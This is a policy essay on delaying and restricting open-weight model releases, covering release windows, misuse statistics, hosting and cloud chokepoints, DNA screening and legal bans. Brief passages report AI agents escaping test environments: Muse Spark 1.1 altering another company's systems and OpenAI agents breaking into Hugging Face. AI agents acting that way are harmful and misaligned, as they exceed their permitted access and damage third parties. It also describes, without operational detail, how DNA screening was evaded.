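The delay also withheld less than it appears to have. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2's base model more training, and GLM-5.2 had been available for download since June. A well-funded group with a similar training programme could have started from those weights without waiting for Z.ai. Few groups could have done this in two weeks, but a model that was already public could clearly be trained to have the new abilities.

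The window probably did some good. Security partners got a head start, and everyone else learned roughly how capable the model was before attackers could download it. But a window is meant to produce findings while the developer can still act on them, and the report that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks came about two months after publication.

### Thinking Machines and Meta

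Thinking Machines proposes a more flexible arrangement, in which defenders would get access to the hosted model first so they could find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers could study its inner workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. At each step the company would "choose the most open option the evidence supports", and it accepts that the weights of some models may never be released.

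Hosted fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines already sells as Tinker, is the most useful of these stages for judging an open release. Customers can train the model on their own data, as they could if they had the weights, but the company can monitor them and cut off their access. This is riskier than ordinary hosted use but less risky than publishing the weights.

The plan is better than a fixed release date, but Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what should halt progress. It says it will publish stop conditions later. Inkling did not go through all the stages. Its full weights were on Hugging Face when the company introduced it in July, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company held back only the weights of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing. Skipping stages was defensible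 for Inkling, which was no more dangerous than other models already available, but nobody has yet seen the plan applied to a difficult case.

Meta's window was much longer, at 71 days. The company launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model on 5 August 2026 and promised five days later to open it (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026). It published the weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

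Meta announced in October that the model had received additional safety training and had met the thresholds in the company's own framework. It did not mention a decision by the board. Meta published detailed results in a model card but listed the full evaluation report as "available soon", so people could download the weights before they could read the full case for releasing them.

Evidence about a closed model may not apply to an open one. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, written for the first closed model in the series, attributes part of the reduction in catastrophic risk to "deployment safeguards", which are not included when someone downloads a model's weights.

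An accident involving Muse Spark 1.1 shows why a longer window can be useful. An outside testing firm misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which let the model get onto the internet and alter another company's internal systems. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that Meta disclosed this on 5 August, although the model had been on sale since 9 July. If Meta had opened the weights two weeks after launch, the public would have learned of the accident too late to object.

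### What a quiet window proves

Suppose a developer logs 100,000 sessions while holding the weights back and finds no serious misuse. Let f be the true rate of serious misuse per session. If the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − f)^100,000, which is very close to e^(−100,000 × f). This chance falls to 5% when 100,000 × f is about 3, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000.

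An upper limit of 3 cases in 100,000 uses would still allow 3,000 cases of serious misuse if people used the model 100 million times after release. To lower that limit to three cases in 100 million uses, the developer would need to observe 100 million sessions without serious misuse, as many as the later uses it wanted to predict.

The same reasoning gives a value for q, the chance that waiting reveals the danger. If n is the number of sessions and the developer notices every case, then:

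q = 1 − e^(−n × f)

In the earlier worked example, holding back the open model was worthwhile only if q was at least 25%. With 100,000 sessions, q reaches that level only if misuse occurs at least once in about every 350,000 sessions. If it occurs once in ten million, q is only 1%, but 100 million later uses would still produce about ten cases. That number would be minor for attempted fraud but serious for attempted biological attacks.

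Even these figures are too optimistic, because the same person often accounts for many sessions. If 100,000 sessions came from only 2,000 customers, the developer could conclude only that fewer than about 0.15% of such customers misuse the model, so as many as 1,500 of a million later users might still do so. If the monitor misses half of all cases, each of these limits doubles.

A larger problem is that both the users and the product change when the weights are released. Customers who know that a company records their requests and payments will behave better than people using a private copy. The hosted model still has its safeguards, which stop some attempts that would otherwise succeed. Serious attackers can also wait. Anyone who wanted GLM-5.3 for a crime in mid-August knew that the weights would be available by the end of the month, and had little reason to leave evidence on Z.ai's servers.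 More sessions cannot correct for this, because they would come from the same well-behaved customers.

Casper and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. A developer that offers hosted fine-tuning as a step towards release will usually not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. They argue that malicious users would then have little incentive to disguise what they were doing. Customers could also remove the model's safeguards, as they could from a downloaded copy. Lifting the restrictions would do less to stop criminals from waiting for the release, because someone who will soon be able to train a private copy has a good reason not to train a monitored one.

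The absence of observed harm is stronger evidence of safety when people have been trying to cause harm. If fifty skilled teams spend a month attempting attacks with modified versions of a model in a controlled setting and fail, that is much better evidence than a month of ordinary use without incident. Ordinary use is good at exposing faults that many people run into, such as GPT-4o's flattery. So a developer should give the public access to the model while holding back the weights to find common faults, and rely on hired attackers to find the rare and terrible ones.

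### Closed models as an early warning

The NTIA's "policymaking runway" applies the same idea to the whole industry. No open-weight developer has to delay a release, because the lag between closed and open models provides the time to gather evidence.

Something like this has already happened in cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The company gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so that they could prepare. GLM-5.3 appeared four months later. Accidents with closed models also served as warnings. In the summer, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment during a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

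Governments can directly measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July, the American and British AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight model, on the 41 ExploitBench tasks. It never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, whereas the best closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. That was a fair reading of Kimi K3, but it was soon out of date. By Z.ai's own measurements a month later, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a broader measure of progress through the same tasks, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's best model.

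The lag also varies by ability. On CyberGym, a test of triggering known software bugs, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's model, released only two months earlier, and the 83.6% of OpenAI's. noze cautions that reproducing a known bug is easier than discovering a new one, and that the benchmark's maintainers had not listed the GLM-5.3 score when Z.ai announced it. Still, within a single field, open-weight models roughly matched closed models on one skill and remained well behind on another. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of a general lag of 6 to 12 months, but an official who planned around such an average could be half a year late for the ability that mattered.

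Closed models give no early warning of a dangerous ability if an open-weight model acquires it first. That could happen because the open-weight model's developer trained hard for that ability, as Z.ai did for finding flaws, or because closed developers deliberately left the dangerous subject out of their training data. The warning also comes too late if the lag between closed and open-weight models is shorter than the time officials need to notice a danger and respond to it. If they take one month to confirm a warning and three to act on it, the lag must be at least four months, not counting the time defenders need.

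The better the safeguards on closed models work, the less misuse anybody sees, and the easier it is to conclude that the underlying ability is harmless. Officials who want a warning about open-weight models therefore have to test closed ones with the safeguards switched off, as the two institutes did in July. They also have to consider the interests of anyone giving such a warning. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman may well be right, but OpenAI sells a competing closed model.

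### The pressure to publish on time

Holding back the weights for a time is less of a sacrifice for a developer than it seems. While Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, no other company could host the model, and Z.ai was selling subscriptions at $18 to $168 a month. A company in that position may welcome a few weeks' delay for commercial reasons, and it can justify the delay publicly on safety grounds.

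The longer a developer holds back the weights, the more pressure it faces to release them. Customers who chose an open-weight developer so that their code would never leave their own machines cannot use the model yet, and a rival may publish first. Zuckerberg complained in August that American "restrictions" benefit "foreign labs" (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). The developer may also be short of money. Z.ai's shares fell nearly 4% on the day it announced GLM-5.3, and a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst called its finances "completely unsustainable", though the analyst blamed the cost of running its models, not the delay.

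Holding the weights back also hurts some defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping, so it used GLM-5.2, whose weights it could download. A security team in the same position in mid-August could not have run the stronger GLM-5.3 on its own machines. This loss belongs in D, and could be a substantial part of D for a model that is good at security work.

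Public promises make it harder to hold the weights back. Before the window had produced much evidence, both Z.ai and Meta told customers that the weights were coming, so withholding them would have meant breaking their word. Meta has been more careful with its next model, Muse Spark 1.3. When it released the model in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). That is frustrating for anyone planning to build on the model, but it leaves Meta free to decide either way.

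A developer could avoid much of this problem by promising a date for the decision rather than the release, and publishing the stop conditions at the same time. Customers would know when to expect an answer, and a hold could not continue indefinitely. Ideally, someone outside the company would check the decision. Meta's board is a step in that direction. The American government's voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, according to MacCarthy.

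### Halfway between hosted and open

If full publication cannot be reversed, a more limited form of access that still gave users most of what they want would help. Casper and colleagues describe three technical candidates. None counts as an open-weight release, because users could not run the complete model independently, but a developer might use one as a stage before full publication.

In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest stays on the developer's server. Users keep some control over their data, and the developer can still end access by turning off its part. However, attackers can try to reconstruct the missing part by studying its inputs and outputs. They can do this easily with small models, and nobody knows how much harder it becomes with a large model or a larger hidden part. Splitting also makes a language model slow, because the two machines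 have to exchange data for every token it produces.

Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, so a copied file will not run on other hardware. This would suit a bank or ministry that can buy approved machines, but it would exclude many of the small developers and researchers whom open weights are supposed to help.

The third candidate is homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. The developer would publish the model in encrypted form, and only the developer could encrypt users' requests for it, so anyone the developer refused to serve could not use the model. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but GLM-5.3 has thousands of times as many.

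A simpler option is to give the ordinary weights only to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* says some future models may be available only on such terms. But a single leak can defeat these checks, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Hosted fine-tuning avoids that risk because the weights never leave the developer's servers. However, a hospital that needs to keep patient records in the building couldn't use it, because it would have to send the records to those servers.

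## Restricting use through hosting sites, cloud providers and suppliers

Nobody can recall published weights, but people who favour acting after release argue that a regulator doesn't need to reach every copy. Someone who wants to do harm with a model has to find the weights, run them on a suitable computer and act on the results. Each step usually depends on a company or on something scarce, and a regulator can impose duties on the company or control the supply. Such a point of control is called a chokepoint.

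In August 2026, MacCarthy argued that American safety reviews should cover open-weight models, and that reviews are ineffective unless the government can ban a model that fails. He expects a ban to work because people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law applies to all of these companies. He says a ban would drive the model "underground", where ordinary businesses would avoid it as they avoid stolen credit cards. Critics say that only criminals would then have the model. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun bans, and that countries have banned guns anyway and become much safer.

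The comparison with guns makes a ban look easier to enforce than it would be, because guns can't be copied for free. Child abuse imagery, which MacCarthy also mentions, is a closer comparison. It is illegal and still circulates, but reputable sites remove it when they find it. A ban on a model could plausibly achieve about as much. How much harm that would prevent depends on who does the harm and which hosting sites, cloud providers and suppliers they can avoid.

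### Hosting sites

A hosting site could delete a model's files and block new uploads if a government order names the model or it fails a safety test. Tse and colleagues describe two ways to identify altered versions, whose digital fingerprints differ from the original's. One is to infer which original a model descends from, and the other is to check for a watermark that the developer hid in the weights. People can defeat both with some effort, but most casual uploaders won't try.

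A binding order to hosting sites would remove more copies than the withdrawals so far. It would have made Hugging Face take down the unofficial copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that appeared there after Runway withdrew the original, but it would not have removed the copies on private disks and file-sharing networks.

Existing American law gives officials little basis for such an order. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not apply to published weights, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains, and the government dropped it later that year. Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) examines the alternatives. Export rules generally exclude freely published software. Putting a developer on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign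 organisations, restricts what Americans may supply to it but does not stop them from downloading its models. A ban under the president's emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

Congress could pass a law for this purpose, but it might face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections either way. MacCarthy is right that Hugging Face is within US jurisdiction, but most of the law needed to regulate it this way doesn't exist yet.

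### Where export controls can work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. This position lies between advocating a ban and believing that nothing can be done.

According to *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026), export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. This suggests that physical goods are better chokepoints, since customs officers can stop a crate of chips but not a file that people have already copied around the world. Stout also considers services and transactions better targets, and thinks that restrictions on them have the best chance of surviving in court. One template is the American order against Kaspersky,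 a Russian maker of antivirus software.

Chips are the clearest case, because the largest models need many of them and the government already requires licences to export the most powerful chips. But chip controls work slowly and affect every model at once. If officials discover that a model is dangerous two months after its release, a new restriction on chip sales will not affect the chips people already own. The controls also become less effective over time. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that they can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Stout cites a study which found that a 2007 American export rule reduced Chinese imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but also led the affected firms to spend more on research and file more patents in the same technologies.

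### Companies that run models for others

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. They pay a company to run the model on its own servers, and the company can monitor users and cut off their access, much as the developer of a closed model can. Stout suggests that such firms may be able to prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else, because they also see how customers open accounts, pay and disguise their location.

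People can get around customer checks. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to stop them, and a small company reselling access to open models would probably be worse at keeping such users out. The volume of requests may have helped expose those accounts, and someone who needs only thirty answers about a virus would leave much less activity to detect.

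The law is unsettled here too. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But Harvard Law Review points out that the rules exempt software in the form a computer executes, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the original program from it. By analogy, letting a foreigner use a hosted model may not be an export either.

### Rented servers

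A cloud provider that only rents out computers knows much less. It can see who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but usually not which model is running or why. Even if it could identify the model, it might not be able to tell a criminal hacker from a security firm testing a client's defences, because both might run the model in the same way.

Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, ten of whom are criminals. Its monitoring system catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag nine criminals and about 1,000 innocent customers, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false. The provider could cut off everyone flagged, which would be unfair and bad for business, or pay people to investigate each case. It could instead search customers' disks for the files of a banned model, but an encrypted or compressed copy would go undetected.

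Customer checks would still deter some people, because a criminal who has to show a passport may look for another provider. The provider can also keep records that help the police after an attack. Neither benefit depends on the provider recognising an attack in progress.

### Private machines and foreign clouds

People can get weights from file-sharing networks, as they did with Meta's LLaMA. Hedlin (2026) also notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some models are small enough to run on a personal device, where an order to a cloud provider would not affect them. MacCarthy's claim that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a commercial cloud is therefore too strong.

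MacCarthy concedes that US law cannot easily reach foreign facilities, companies and customers. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, of using export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. If the accusation is true, even controls on physical hardware can be evaded, because a company that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them in another country. Tech Policy Press' *AI export controls need a touchup, not an overhaul* warns that broad restrictions may make this worse by sending users to other jurisdictions and leaving officials knowing less about where models end up.

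MacCarthy proposes cooperation, above all with China. He points out that the United States and China already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He would also require any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules, which would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate. Cooperation could work for a few dangers that both governments fear, such as biological weapons.

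However, Webster (2026) suggests in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance encouraging open source with keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster describes a July speech in which Xi Jinping urged countries to do both, in consecutive points. Until the government decides, a model that an American order removes from Hugging Face could remain available on a Chinese site.

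### App stores and payment firms

App stores matter mainly for phones. Apple or Google could remove an app that comes with a banned model or downloads one, and most people would not look for another way to install it. On a laptop, people can install software from anywhere, so removing the app from a store would achieve little. Restrictions on apps are somewhat easier to defend legally than restrictions on weights alone. After courts blocked the 2020 restrictions on TikTok, Congress passed a law in 2024 that forbade app stores and hosting companies to distribute the app while it remained under Chinese control, and the Supreme Court upheld it. That law concerned foreign ownership and users' data, so it may be an imperfect precedent for restricting a dangerous model.

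Pressure from payment companies led Civitai to delete at least 50,000 models of real people, faster than any legislature could have acted. Payment companies can drop a customer over a complaint or a newspaper story, without a court order. This lets them act quickly, but it also means that nobody outside the company has to approve the decision. They also have power only over businesses that need to be paid, so they can put pressure on a site that sells fake sexual images but not on a volunteer who gives a model away.

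### What an order would prevent

Suppose the government orders hosting sites, model-serving companies and cloud providers to drop a dangerous model. The order stops 90% of the harm that casual misusers would have done and 10% of the harm that determined ones would have done. If determined misusers account for 80% of the total harm, the order prevents

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

or 26% of it. If they account for only 20%, as they might for fake sexual images, the same order prevents 74%.

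In the earlier worked example, publishing the open model immediately was the better choice only if later measures could prevent more than 60% of the harm. An order that prevents 26% falls well short of that. To do better against determined people, a regulator needs a chokepoint that they can't avoid by running the model on a private computer.

### Synthetic DNA

Someone who has used a model to plan a biological attack still has to make the pathogen. One way is to build it from synthetic DNA, which laboratories routinely order online. Many suppliers compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. This screening works the same way whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or none.

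DNA synthesis suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards. The consortium estimated that its members had roughly 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) repeats this estimate but warns that nobody knows how much DNA is shipped without screening.

A test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed how little those safeguards could achieve. Under FBI oversight, two graduate students used simple tricks to disguise orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. Of 38 suppliers, 36 sent the fragments, including 12 of the 13 consortium members, according to DC Journal. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) reported that the researchers also obtained the genetic material for the poison ricin, and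 concluded that nearly all the screening practices in use in October 2023 had failed. Kevin Esvelt, whose laboratory ran the test, called getting the DNA "surprisingly easy" (Esvelt, in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*). Assembling the fragments into a virus takes laboratory skills that most novices lack, but a determined group might well have them.

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its framework for screening synthetic DNA orders with a stricter policy. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, laboratories that receive federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA.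 The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, which suppliers used to vouch for themselves. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside the laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

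The largest gap is that none of this binds a privately funded laboratory, or a supplier that sells only to private customers. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close it, and NTI wants legislators to merge them into a law that covers every supplier. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in the journal Science, quotes scientists on other gaps. Esvelt pointed out that an attacker could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter existing DNA without ordering a whole genome. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

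The policy also has no force abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that this may not matter if foreign suppliers must screen in order to sell to American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

Meanwhile, technology is making screening harder. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) report that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough, because new methods can assemble genomes from very short pieces. They add that AI agents may help people get past many current screening systems unless suppliers update them. Their organisation, the non-profit Sentinel Bio, is working on screening shorter pieces and plans to extend controls to contract laboratories, automated laboratories and live pathogens. As far as they know, nobody works full-time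 on securing benchtop machines.

### When an attack needs something a supplier can refuse

Return to the order that prevented 26% of the harm, and suppose that every harmful use of the model requires synthetic DNA. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* sets targets for 2030 under which more than 80% of suppliers would screen orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those recognise a disguised order, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being refused. The order leaves 74% of the harm, and screening stops 72% of that, so the two measures together prevent

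1 − 0.74 × 0.28 ≈ 0.79

or 79%. With the refusal rate from the MIT test, 2 out of 38, the total would be only 30%.

A determined attacker won't give up after one refusal, though. If determined attackers each try three suppliers that decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.72³, or about 37%, and the total harm prevented falls to 54%. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen will order from one of them, which is why IFP wants suppliers and officials to keep that information vague. If a supplier reports the first refused order and the FBI stops the attacker before a second, the total returns to 79%.

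These figures probably overstate how much harm the two measures would prevent together, because someone skilled enough to get around the order is also more likely to get around the screening. Even so, a physical chokepoint such as DNA screening could change the decision about releasing a model. In the earlier example, publishing at once is better than a short hold if later measures prevent 79% of the harm, but the hold is slightly better if they prevent 54%. Withdrawing a model does least against biological attacks, so effective DNA screening would help most where other measures are weakest. DNA screening offers no protection against cyberattacks or fake images, which require no comparable material.

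### Privacy, research and lawful users

Checks on models affect many more people than checks on DNA. A law firm or hospital may run an open-weight model on a rented server because no outsider reads its data. It would lose that privacy, as would a criminal, if the provider inspected customers' files to find banned models. Identity checks on everyone who downloads a model would go further still. Just Security argues that they would destroy the core of open access and probably stifle American innovation, while doing little about misuse at home. Students and independent researchers would find it hardest to prove a legitimate purpose, and some of them look for faults in these models.

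Intermediaries also tend to remove more than the law demands when they face penalties for removing too little. In September 2026, Lawfare described a debate in Washington over measures that included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Many of the signatories make money when people use such models, but their worry is reasonable. A cautious host might drop every Chinese model to avoid a lawsuit over one. In that case, Hugging Face's security team would have lost GLM-5.2, which it relied on to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

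DNA screening has drawbacks too. Esvelt expects the new policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Sequences can be valuable trade secrets, though some screening systems can already check an order without revealing it. Delays would also be a problem for a laboratory working on a vaccine during an outbreak. IFP's targets include keeping synthetic DNA cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers. Even so, these burdens fall on a fairly small group of laboratories and suppliers, many of which already screen. In an open letter that GEN published in June 2026, AI developers and life scientists who disagree about much else in AI policy asked legislators to make screening mandatory.

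## Banning possession or use after release

An order to hosting sites and cloud providers does not affect copies that people already run at home. A government can reach those people by making it a crime to possess or use the model. How much harm such a law prevents depends on exactly what it forbids, because that determines what police must find and what prosecutors must prove.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

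Under a ban on possession, the prosecutor has to show that a file on the defendant's computer is the banned model or counts as a version of it, and usually that the defendant knew this. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, so the police can act before harm occurs. But they first have to find the file, which may be on an encrypted disk in someone's home.

A ban on distribution requires proof that the defendant offered or sent the model to other people. Distribution is easier to detect than possession or use, because anyone who wants to spread a model has to let strangers find it. However, people who only downloaded the model do not violate the ban and can keep their copies.

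Regulators mostly enforce bans on business or government use through audits, fines and contracts, and seldom need a criminal court. They have to show that the organisation ran the model, perhaps inside a product it bought. Most organisations would obey, because they keep records, employ lawyers and have staff who might report a breach.

A government can also keep the model legal and punish people for harmful uses of it. Prosecutors then have to prove the fraud, break-in or attack, and the choice of model matters only as evidence. This needs little new law because most of these acts are already crimes. But the police usually act after the harm has occurred.

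A Wisconsin case shows that American courts can treat possession differently from harmful acts. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a man with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, because the Supreme Court had long ago protected the private possession of obscene material at home. The charges of producing the images and sending some to a minor went ahead, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

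### Britain's ban on abuse-image generators

Britain has gone furthest in banning models themselves. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" includes a program, a service or information in electronic form, which is broad enough to cover a model's weights.

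The prosecutor must prove that somebody made or adapted the tool for this purpose and that the defendant had it or supplied it. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they did not know or have reason to suspect what the tool was, or that someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A website that unknowingly stores such a model commits no offence if it removes the model promptly on finding out.

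The offence depends on purpose, so the ordinary version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 stays legal even though offenders adapt it. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government promises that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The offence is meant to close a gap in the law, because the images were already illegal in Britain but the models that offenders had fine-tuned to produce them were not. Some offenders sold such models at a large profit. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

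These models have almost no lawful use, so banning them deprives the public of very little. The main exception is testing, which is needed to find out what the models can do. The Act therefore lets a minister authorise chosen organisations to possess them for testing.

Nobody can yet say whether the ban works. On 25 August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed the offence as not in force anywhere in the United Kingdom. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Making the images themselves illegal has evidently not stopped the growth, though growth might have been faster without that law, and many offenders live in other countries.

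Parliament chose a narrower ban for tools that make fake intimate images. The offence in *Purported intimate image generators* covers making, adapting and supplying such a tool, but not possessing one. Hanson and Levitt (2026) write in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the test is whether a reasonable person would think the tool was made or supplied for this use. A prosecutor therefore does not have to prove what the maker privately intended. In October the Home Office gave police guidance on these offences in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

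Minnesota's ban on similar tools goes further by imposing strict liability, so a company can be liable without intending or knowing about the misuse. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in July 2026. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for the tools or for Musk, but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. The case has reached a federal appeals court, and Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks it may settle what state of mind makes an AI company liable. That would matter a lot to developers of open-weight models, because they know that someone will misuse their work but don't know who will do it or how.

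### Bans on Chinese models

In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors with its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit the import of AI technology developed in China. Wilful violations would have carried up to 20 years in prison, and critics read the bill as covering anyone who downloaded DeepSeek's weights. Prosecutors would have had to prove where a model came from but not that it was dangerous, so the ban would have covered a harmless Chinese translation model but not a dangerous American model. The bill has not become law.

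Governments have had more success with bans on their own devices. Texas and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from official devices within days of the scare over its R1 model, and in February 2025 Australia ordered its agencies to remove all DeepSeek products, apps and web services. Congress told the Pentagon to do the same that December. These bans are easy to enforce because the government owns the devices and employs their users.

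Government bans on DeepSeek were meant to protect the government's own information, not to stop criminals. The main worry was that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China. The weights do not send data anywhere when an agency runs them on its own servers, although they could still contain biases or hidden flaws. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. An official enforcing a ban on "DeepSeek" must decide whether that version is Chinese or American.

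### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 the United States came close to a much wider ban. In mid-July, the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that one independent index of overall ability ranked the model third in the world and another ranked it second. Moonshot said the model still trailed the best closed models.

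American officials responded within about a week. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of American models, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". Some officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

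Specialists disagreed about how much distillation explained Kimi K3's performance. Dean Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, did not think it could account for it. Uren cites a source close to the administration who claims that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

Opponents of a ban organised quickly. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies published a letter citing a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. They wrote that denying them models that foreign rivals could still use would be a "tax on intelligence". In an essay published by the Atlantic Council, the lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras similarly argued that the government should regulate "conduct, not code". He asked what a ban would mean for a Chinese model that an American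 start-up had improved, or for a derivative hosted in Europe.

The larger companies' letter, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed on 24 July. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after release, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want targeted legal action against the unlawful copying of closed models. Microsoft has changed its position on openness since 2000, when, as Schnapper-Casteras recalls, its chief executive said the free operating system Linux had "the characteristics of communism".

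Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend after first abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

Amodei replied for Anthropic on Monday 27 July, the day the weights were due. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that barring American businesses from using them would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal. He proposed tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable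 models, open or closed.

Amodei also said he had not signed because he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, though he agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition.

Amodei is right about criminals. If legitimate businesses would do 2% of the harm from a model, and a ban stopped 90% of that but none of the harm from criminals, it would prevent 1.8% of the total. The possibility of hidden flaws in Chinese models is a better reason to restrict business use, but it applies mainly to sensitive work, where the government can already refuse to buy those models.

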